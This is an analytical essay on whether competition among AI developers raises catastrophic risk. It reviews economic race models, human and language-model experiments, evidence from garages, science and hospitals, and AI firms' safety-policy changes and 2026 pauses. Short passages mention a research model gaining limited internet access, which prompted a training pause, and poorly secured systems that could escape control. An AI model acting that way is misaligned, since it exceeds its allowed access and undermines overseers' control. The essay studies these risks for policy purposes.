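Disputes ended in private deals when, as with Sun and Microsoft, the injured party wanted something the other side could provide, such as money or access to customers. They produced public rules when no such deal could end them, or when one side wanted a precedent more than a payment. A legislature can't accept a settlement, such as $3,000 a book, in exchange for dropping a bill, although its members can accept campaign money.

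A public rule does not necessarily protect the public. The two court precedents in the table both favour the stronger party, because Thomson Reuters and the Pentagon had the means to fight to the end. The state laws, written by legislators who answer to voters and have no AI models to sell, are the clearest gain for outsiders. But those laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and leave them free to decide how fast to do it.

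## Why might more competitors make an AI race more dangerous?

Where the law doesn't limit the pace of AI development, that pace depends largely on what each developer gains by going faster. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how developers choose their pace. In most of the models that vary the number of competitors, adding competitors increases the danger. In other models, rivals can restrain themselves if they can watch and respond to one another.

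*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is.

Suppose skill and precautions are measured on the same scale, where a precaution level of 0.3 means a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. The best team is 0.1 ahead of the second in skill, and both know it. If the second team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, it will drop whatever precautions it must to win. The leader will then set its precaution level at only 0.1, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 90%. If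 the teams were less hostile, and valued a rival's safe victory half as much as their own, the leader could raise its precaution level to 0.2.

More teams increase the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that the danger increases when teams know more about one another. A leading team that learns a rival is just behind will abandon almost all its precautions.

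### What a month's delay costs a developer

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a similar race quantitatively. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The developers compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them.

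Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Delay can reduce the total because it gives safety research more time before models become more powerful.

In an even race, a developer accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least

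Nr + k(N − 1)p

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects the preference for receiving money sooner. The number k measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

Suppose there are three developers, r is 0.25%, and k is 0.075. Each developer's other stake in the business is worth 1, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 3, so its expected total is 2. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces that total by 0.05, or 2.5%. Receiving the money later reduces it by another 0.25%, for a combined loss of 2.75%. But one developer's delay removes only a third of the cumulative hazard that a delay by all three would remove. So it waits only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard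 by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

A common rule that delayed all three developers would leave their odds unchanged and remove that danger entirely. For the industry, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut cumulative hazard by just 0.25%. A racing developer would need a cut 33 times as large to justify waiting, because it could lose the prize and because it gains nothing from protecting its rivals, who would also lose everything in a catastrophe. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality.

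### Two, three or four developers

A new competitor raises the hurdle in both ways, because each developer then accounts for a smaller part of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share of industry value, p, falls as the number of developers, N, rises, because each new developer adds a stake of its own besides the prize. But (N − 1)p increases, from 0.60 with two developers to 1.00 with three and 1.29 with four.

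In Gan's main scenario, the first months of delay prevent more danger than later ones, so a developer with a higher hurdle stops delaying sooner.

| | p | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two racing developers** | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three racing developers** | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
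| **Four racing developers** | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three under a common rule** | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Four developers already use 95% of their computing power for capability research, which is the most they can use because the other 5% goes to safety. Adding a fifth developer would not change their speed.

The comparison depends on Gan's questionable assumption that the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same however many developers there are, so when a fourth developer enters, the systems of the other three become less dangerous. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the hurdle is about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. A fourth competitor would then make each developer slightly more willing to wait. Total danger still rose with every added developer in Gan's calculations, which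 covered up to five, because there were more sources of it.

### What would slow the race

Gan removed each of the two causes of racing in turn. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, three developers would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still affected who won but each developer took full account of the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33%. Both reductions are large because the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to its gains from speed.

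In Gan's model, the better way to slow developers depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan reset the model so that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduced that chance to about 4%, and the racing hurdle fell to 1.7%. In this version, making developers bear the full danger slowed them more than removing the prize for speed did. A policymaker who puts the risk at 25% therefore has more reason to consider liability, while one who puts it at 75% has more reason to consider the size of the prize.

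Developers also respond to better safety work by going faster, which cancels some of the benefit. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race.

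Unilateral restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three developers cut its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same level would achieve. Rivals don't always slow down, either. For small changes in an even race among N developers, they slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's other stake, and otherwise they speed up. This condition always holds with two developers, but the prize must be worth more than three times the other stake with three developers and more than eight times with four.

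If every developer immediately published whatever it learned about making models more capable, the race would end without any rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Because its research would advance everyone's models, each developer would also have to weigh all the resulting danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. Gan shows that developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

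This result is appealing because openness also disperses power, but it requires much more openness than today's open-weight models provide. Each developer has a reason to cheat, because publishing a discovery late or keeping some discoveries secret still gives it a lead. Gan also leaves out that foreign developers could use the published findings. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation doesn't include the risk that people deliberately use published discoveries to do harm.

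### How much the numbers prove

The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the share of computing power that racing developers spend on capability research, then chose k so that the race would produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a head start for competition to explain developers' speed, but it can't show that competition is the explanation. In this case, a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, which doesn't seem extreme.

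For some inputs, no value of k produces the assumed race. This happens, for example, when the period is shorter than about 13 months, which concentrates the danger in less time. Hurrying then has a safety benefit, because developers spend fewer months in each dangerous stage. With the original value of k and a period of 9 or 12 months, developers go as fast as they can.

The calculation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality would then be enough to push developers past the assumed speed, even if the prize were a lottery. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates, 5% to 10%, are below that threshold. Those estimates don't assume a race at full speed, so the right figure for the model is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

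Slowing down also helps only if developers learn more about safety in the meantime. If safety research added no knowledge over time, delay would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, again following the AI Futures Project. No experiment supports that figure. The direction of Gan's results is more credible than their size, but even the direction can change if the danger comes from a different source.

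### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Gan assumes that each developer has its own computing power, so a new competitor adds to the total. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead consider firms that share a pool of scarce resources and divide them between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In this setting, when more firms share the same pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

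They also found a critical number of firms above which all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be safe or catastrophic. If it's safe, the winner gains 10. If it's catastrophic, every firm loses 30, whoever built it. Winning is worth 5 − 15 = −10 on average, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm can expect to lose 15 if it drops out and only 10 if it wins. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda said firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

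This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. When a race has more than the critical number of competitors, each firm would be better off if a law stopped everyone, so its chief executive could sincerely want strict rules while spending billions on the race.

The number of firms also affects whether restricting their resources makes AI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also use the extra resources to improve safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. Limiting computing power could therefore make AI safer when there are many firms but more dangerous when there are few.

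Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about unilateral restraint. In their analysis, if one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly and invest in safety, they slow down too. In Gan's analysis, rivals also slow down when one developer makes a drastic cut, but not nearly enough to replace a common rule. Much depends on whether the restrained firm can make its promise believable, which is hard for a company whose investors expect growth.

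In the invented example, a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage firms from racing. If each firm lost 300 instead of 30, winning would be worth −145 and dropping out −150, so racing would still be better by 5. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect, because the same loss appears on both sides of the comparison. Tan's model has two players, and the winner takes almost everything. As the losses from a catastrophe rise, the players race in more situations where racing is a bad bet.

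Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both players, so that the loss no longer cancels out. The other is to make the winner share the prize. Liability is the less convincing remedy for the worst disasters, since no court could collect damages after human extinction. Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

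The cancellation effect requires the danger to be the same whether a player races or waits. That is plausible if a rival is certain to go ahead at full speed. The research organisation RAND also found, in a model of a race between states, that incentives favour acceleration, given what governments think they can gain by being first. But if slowing down might lead the rival to slow down too, waiting reduces the danger and the losses no longer cancel.

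### When danger makes rivals slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can see each other's progress. In the model, safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, but only while the more advanced firm is beyond what current safety knowledge can handle.

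Suppose safety progresses at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). When the danger from racing is below that figure, both firms are better off racing and can't sustain a safe pace.

A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)a, because its rival keeps advancing. If the danger is greater than this, the leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races. Always racing at full speed is then no longer an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm wants to abandon on its own), but pacing still is. With g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between the two thresholds, for example at a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing,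 but each will race if it expects the other to, which resembles the assurance game more than the prisoner's dilemma.

Even great danger doesn't guarantee that firms will develop AI at a safe pace. If the leader's AI is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader will keep racing because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Firms would have to start limiting their pace early, before the danger that motivates them to do so is obvious.

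Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a rival can see a firm's progress only when the firm releases a model, the firm can race in private and have a lasting lead by the time the rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten that delay.

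An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can't restart AI development once they stop. The danger comes from developing AI further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit on how long the race lasts, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will stop too. The race can still be long. In one example, the firms stop after about 1.0 units of time if they always split the market evenly, but they can go on until about 3.5 if a more capable model wins a larger share.

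If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other is reckless and will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh usually find that it makes restraint easier. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut more corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching one another, so each can reward the other's restraint and punish a breach. Frontier developers are in an ongoing race, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, but they can't currently see much of one another's unreleased work.

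### When competition makes firms wait

Competition can also make firms too cautious about releasing AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can release a product now or test it first. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its product turns out to be safe.

Suppose two firms have products that are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 30% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 2.6 in liability. Releasing now loses an average of 0.08 in the first period (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.6 = −0.08). If tests would reveal any fault before the next period, the two firms would do best to agree to wait. But suppose a firm that releases alone keeps 65% of the later market instead of 50%. There is a 70% chance that the products are safe and the extra 15% has value, so it is worth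 0.105 on average. This is more than the expected loss of 0.08, so both firms release untested products.

If the two risks are independent, both products are safe only 49% of the time, and the advantage shrinks to about 0.074. A firm then wouldn't release first. But if it expects its rival to release, it releases too, because the two would split the market and each would risk only half the loss, 0.04. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the fear of missing out. Similarity between AI systems is therefore a danger in itself, since developers that build on the same methods are more likely to succeed or fail together.

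When tests are unreliable and the products are similar, both firms may instead wait longer than they would if they could coordinate. Each would like the other to go first, because the rival's experience will reveal whether its own product is safe. This is the clearest case among these models of competition slowing firms down, but it assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than a system that has escaped its developer's control.

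### The power of a single winner

Gan's formula gives a single developer a hurdle of 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. With no rivals to beat or to share the danger, that developer would slow down as much as an industry bound by law. But the calculation does not count the developer's power over everyone else as a drawback. The common rule also maximises the developers' own expected profits, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the public.

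The other models also leave out the danger of domination by whoever builds the AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can sometimes improve welfare by reducing the pressure to race, but the danger they consider is unsafe AI. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Choi and colleagues, harm comes only from disasters or unsafe products. These results can therefore show that fewer developers might take more care, but not that fewer developers would be better overall.

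In the models that include a winner's power, that power is a reason to race. Armstrong's teams take more risks the more they dislike a rival winning. In Tan's model, second place is worth almost nothing because the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically. Limits on what a winner could do with its AI might therefore slow the race as well as protect the public from the winner.

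## Does competition lead companies to cut safety?

Most formal models of AI races predict that developers will take less care when a rival is close, but these models rely on assumptions about how developers weigh speed against danger. Experiments can test how people weigh the two. Economists have also measured how competition affects quality in garages, laboratories and hospitals. AI companies' own conduct is the most relevant evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret.

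### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs recruited online. Each person played a company racing one competitor. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

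Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability rose with the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table gives average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round, together with how often the real players chose unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Actual unsafe choices |
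|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, this is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Against a safe rival, playing safe earns 59 points, while playing unsafe earns 49 at 60% risk and 12 at 90%. Against an unsafe rival, playing unsafe earns 27 and 7 points respectively, while playing safe earns 5. Players' expectations of each other should therefore matter a great deal at these higher risks.

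Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to match their opponents. In a roughly even race, the odds that a player who had just chosen safe would switch to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

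The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe, the one further behind was more likely to choose unsafe next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. The game's rules could also explain the result. Losers face no setback, so a player who is almost sure to lose gives up points by playing safe and avoids hardly any danger. Such a player might choose unsafe after a sensible calculation rather than from fear of being left behind.

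A more basic limitation is that every player had exactly one rival. To test whether competition makes people less careful, the experimenters would have needed some players with no rival, or with several. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too.

### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on its position in the race.

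More competitors didn't consistently make the models less careful. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. But the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction that larger races are more dangerous.

The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Wording also had a large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that asked a language model for advice on such decisions might get an answer that depended mainly on how it phrased the question.

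### Exhaust tests and protein structures

Outside experiments, some of the best evidence that competition can make companies cut corners comes from car exhaust tests in New York State. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests done between 2007 and 2010 at 11,423 sites, mostly private garages. A garage that passes a dirty car breaks the law but pleases the owner, who may come back for repairs worth far more than the test. Garages couldn't attract customers with cheaper tests, because the price was fixed.

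Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passes instead. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the fifth. Garages in their first year, which had few regular customers, reacted about four times as strongly as established ones.

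Two comparisons make it unlikely that garages in dense neighbourhoods pass more cars simply because the cars there are cleaner. Some 442 sites tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Bennett and colleagues also compared cars subject to different rules. Mechanics can hide a fault by clearing a car's computer, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The test allowed two incomplete checks on cars from before 2001, but only one on newer cars. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Making the test harder to cheat therefore removed most of the harm, even though the garages had just as many competitors.

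Scientists can also cut corners to be first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures in a public database with a quality score for each one. Researchers compete hardest over proteins that are likely to make a well-cited paper. But these proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared these researchers with publicly funded groups that had less interest in publishing first. They estimated that competition led the other scientists to finish the most promising structures over four months (about 20%) sooner than the least promising. Those structures were 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality.

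Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined that nobody else was working on their project expected to finish it in 17 months, while those who imagined a likely competitor expected to finish in 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, which lowered an index of care by 3.4%. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Answers about an imagined race are weak evidence by themselves, but these agree with the record of what scientists did.

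Other researchers later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Haste in AI would be similarly tolerable only where a developer can repair the failure afterwards.

### Why competition improved English hospitals

Competition between hospitals in England seems to have saved lives. From 2006, the National Health Service offered every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used records from 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. It found that after the reform, patients at hospitals facing more potential competition were less likely to die and went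 home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

In *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), Bloom, Propper, Seiler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of competition from other differences between areas with many hospitals and areas with few. They used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals where the next election will be tight, so these areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Adding one rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and improved survival after heart attacks. Later researchers disagree about which patients benefited from the 2006 reform, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

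Under an earlier English reform, in the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which bargained over price. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, found that heart attack patients appeared less likely to survive where hospitals faced more competition. Carol Propper worked on all three studies, so opposing views of markets among the researchers are unlikely to explain the different results.

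One explanation is that an authority could easily compare prices but not the quality of care, so a hospital could win a contract by saving money in ways the authority wouldn't notice. After 2006, a hospital couldn't attract patients by being cheaper. Patients also had no reason to accept worse care to save money, because they paid nothing, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the later research.

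But fixed prices can't be the whole explanation, because New York's garages also charged a fixed price. The garages competed on quality as customers saw it, and customers wanted their cars to pass, whereas hospital patients want to survive, which is also what the public wants. Observable quality isn't enough either. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, yet scientists still rush because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first.

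| Setting | Price | Can the buyer judge quality? | Does the buyer want what the public needs? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York exhaust tests** | Fixed | Yes | No | More dirty cars pass |
| **Protein structures** | None, but being first earns most of the credit | Yes, after publication | Partly | Faster and worse work |
| **English hospitals, 1990s** | Negotiated | Poorly | Mostly | Probably more deaths |
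| **English hospitals after 2006** | Fixed | Partly | Yes | Fewer deaths |

An AI developer faces more of the conditions that made competition harmful. It sets its own prices, and coming first can be very valuable. Its customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but not how likely it is to help someone make a weapon. Even if they could, most of the harm would fall on other people, as it does with exhaust fumes. The hospital evidence applies better to ordinary reliability, because a business wants a model that doesn't delete its files or leak its data and can switch to another developer if one does.

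Competition over reliability could also improve safety more broadly. People having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital, yet their survival improved too. Hospitals may have improved their management to attract patients who could choose, which would have helped everyone else as well. Similarly, a developer that builds a strong testing team to satisfy business customers might catch dangerous faults too. Competition would help less with dangers that appear only in unreleased models, since no customer has tried them.

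### What AI companies changed in their safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the tests and safeguards the company requires before it releases a model that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

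OpenAI's reason was that a rival's release could raise the danger so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make little difference. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, because a criminal who can get dangerous help from one model gains little from a second. It is less convincing for loss of control, because each additional poorly secured system is another that could escape. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

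Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. That commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, though a footnote in the October 2024 version already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that under the 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Leads between public models have recently lasted three months at most, so this promise might seldom apply.

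Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy also promised regular public reports on risk.

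These changes are strong evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, since both texts make a safeguard depend on what rivals do. They also make the companies' reasoning public, so critics can hold them to it. But a company that weakens a promise has an interest in blaming someone else. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by resisting binding rules for years. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, a careful developer would have had less to fear from a careless one.

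Changes in practice are harder to trace than changes in wording. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone how many dangerous faults the testers missed.

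### The argument for a race to the top

Amodei argues that a leading developer can start a race to the top by showing that a safety practice is affordable, because rivals then have to copy it or risk losing staff, customers and public trust. Safety policies spread in roughly this way, though the companies weren't simply copying one another. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The British government was also asking developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

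Companies can also copy each other's weaker promises. Anthropic's footnote about its rivals came six months before OpenAI's clause, and Anthropic loosened its policy further ten months after that clause. No public evidence shows that one company's change caused the other's, but when one developer drops a demanding commitment, the next can more easily do the same. Players in the race experiment also tended to match unsafe moves.

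Customers sometimes reward a developer that accepts a limit. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, according to Axios. But the refusal was unusually easy for the public to notice and understand. Few people would know or care whether a company had spent six days or six weeks testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

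In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something that could help with this problem. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often avoided false answers by declining to answer, up to 70% of the time in one test. A company testing its own models has little reason to publish such comparisons, while a rival has the expertise to find faults and some motive to report them.

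Rivalry acted as a check here, though a weak one. All the models were already available to the public, so the findings couldn't delay a release. Each company took part voluntarily and could decline next time. The tests also covered behaviour that developers can compare without revealing how they build their models, which leaves out much of what an outsider would need to know about the most advanced systems.

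### Pauses and delays in 2026

Competition does not make restraint impossible, since OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within a few weeks while its rivals carried on. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

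OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the September pause. Within seven weeks of the pause ending, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI may have finished much of the work on that model before the pause, so a longer interruption could have been more damaging. But the episode is a counterexample to the claim that a developer can't lose even a week or two without falling behind.

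Anthropic's restraint is more surprising because, by its own account, no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In September, Amodei had called for a joint slowdown, but Anthropic delayed its training without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

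It is unclear whether Anthropic had the "significant lead" that its policy mentions. Its best public model was no longer clearly ahead, so either its unreleased models were further ahead or it did more than the policy required. Anthropic risked losing fairly little ground. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and Anthropic had been 5 points ahead earlier that month.

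The benefit may also be small. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and its rivals are free to keep training. The estimate covers only timing, so the delay could be worth much more if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security.

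These cases show that a company can restrain itself unilaterally despite rivalry, though rivalry may still keep such restraint short and partial. Each company chose pauses that it could end by itself, and none of the pauses required it to let a competitor build a lasting lead.

### Investors, officials and more capable models

The companies' record is not enough to separate the effect of competition from the effects of everything else that changed. A good test would compare a developer under strong competition with a similar one under little or none, but all the leading developers had several close rivals throughout 2025 and 2026. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 and delayed a model in November. It had strong competitors both times, so the presence of rivals alone can't explain why it acted differently.

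Pressure from investors is one alternative explanation. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify the multi-trillion-dollar valuations they planned to go public at. A company with no rivals would still feel some of this pressure, because its shareholders would have paid for growth. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, it had completed its share sale and had plenty of cash. That money may have made caution easier to afford, even if its rivals' behaviour hadn't changed.

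Government officials also influence companies' safety policies. A general readiness to give in to pressure is a poor explanation for Anthropic's policy change, although the change could look like a concession because it came in the same week that the Pentagon was threatening to cut the company off. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demands that week and was willing to lose a powerful customer over autonomous weapons and surveillance. But the Trump administration's light regulation gave developers little reason to expect a common rule that would have made a unilateral promise less of a disadvantage.

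The models also became more capable. A more capable model gives its developer a stronger reason to stop when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in September. But the developer also loses more with each week of delay, and a promise written for weaker models can become harder to keep. A developer might therefore both pause more often and promise less, even if the number of rivals stayed the same.

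The public record also makes developers look more careful than they are, because a company that pauses usually announces it and gets some credit, while a company that skips a test has good reason to stay quiet. Outside evaluators' records of when they received each model would be more reliable. If testing time fell whenever a rival was about to release a model and recovered when the rival was late, that would suggest competition was shortening the tests.

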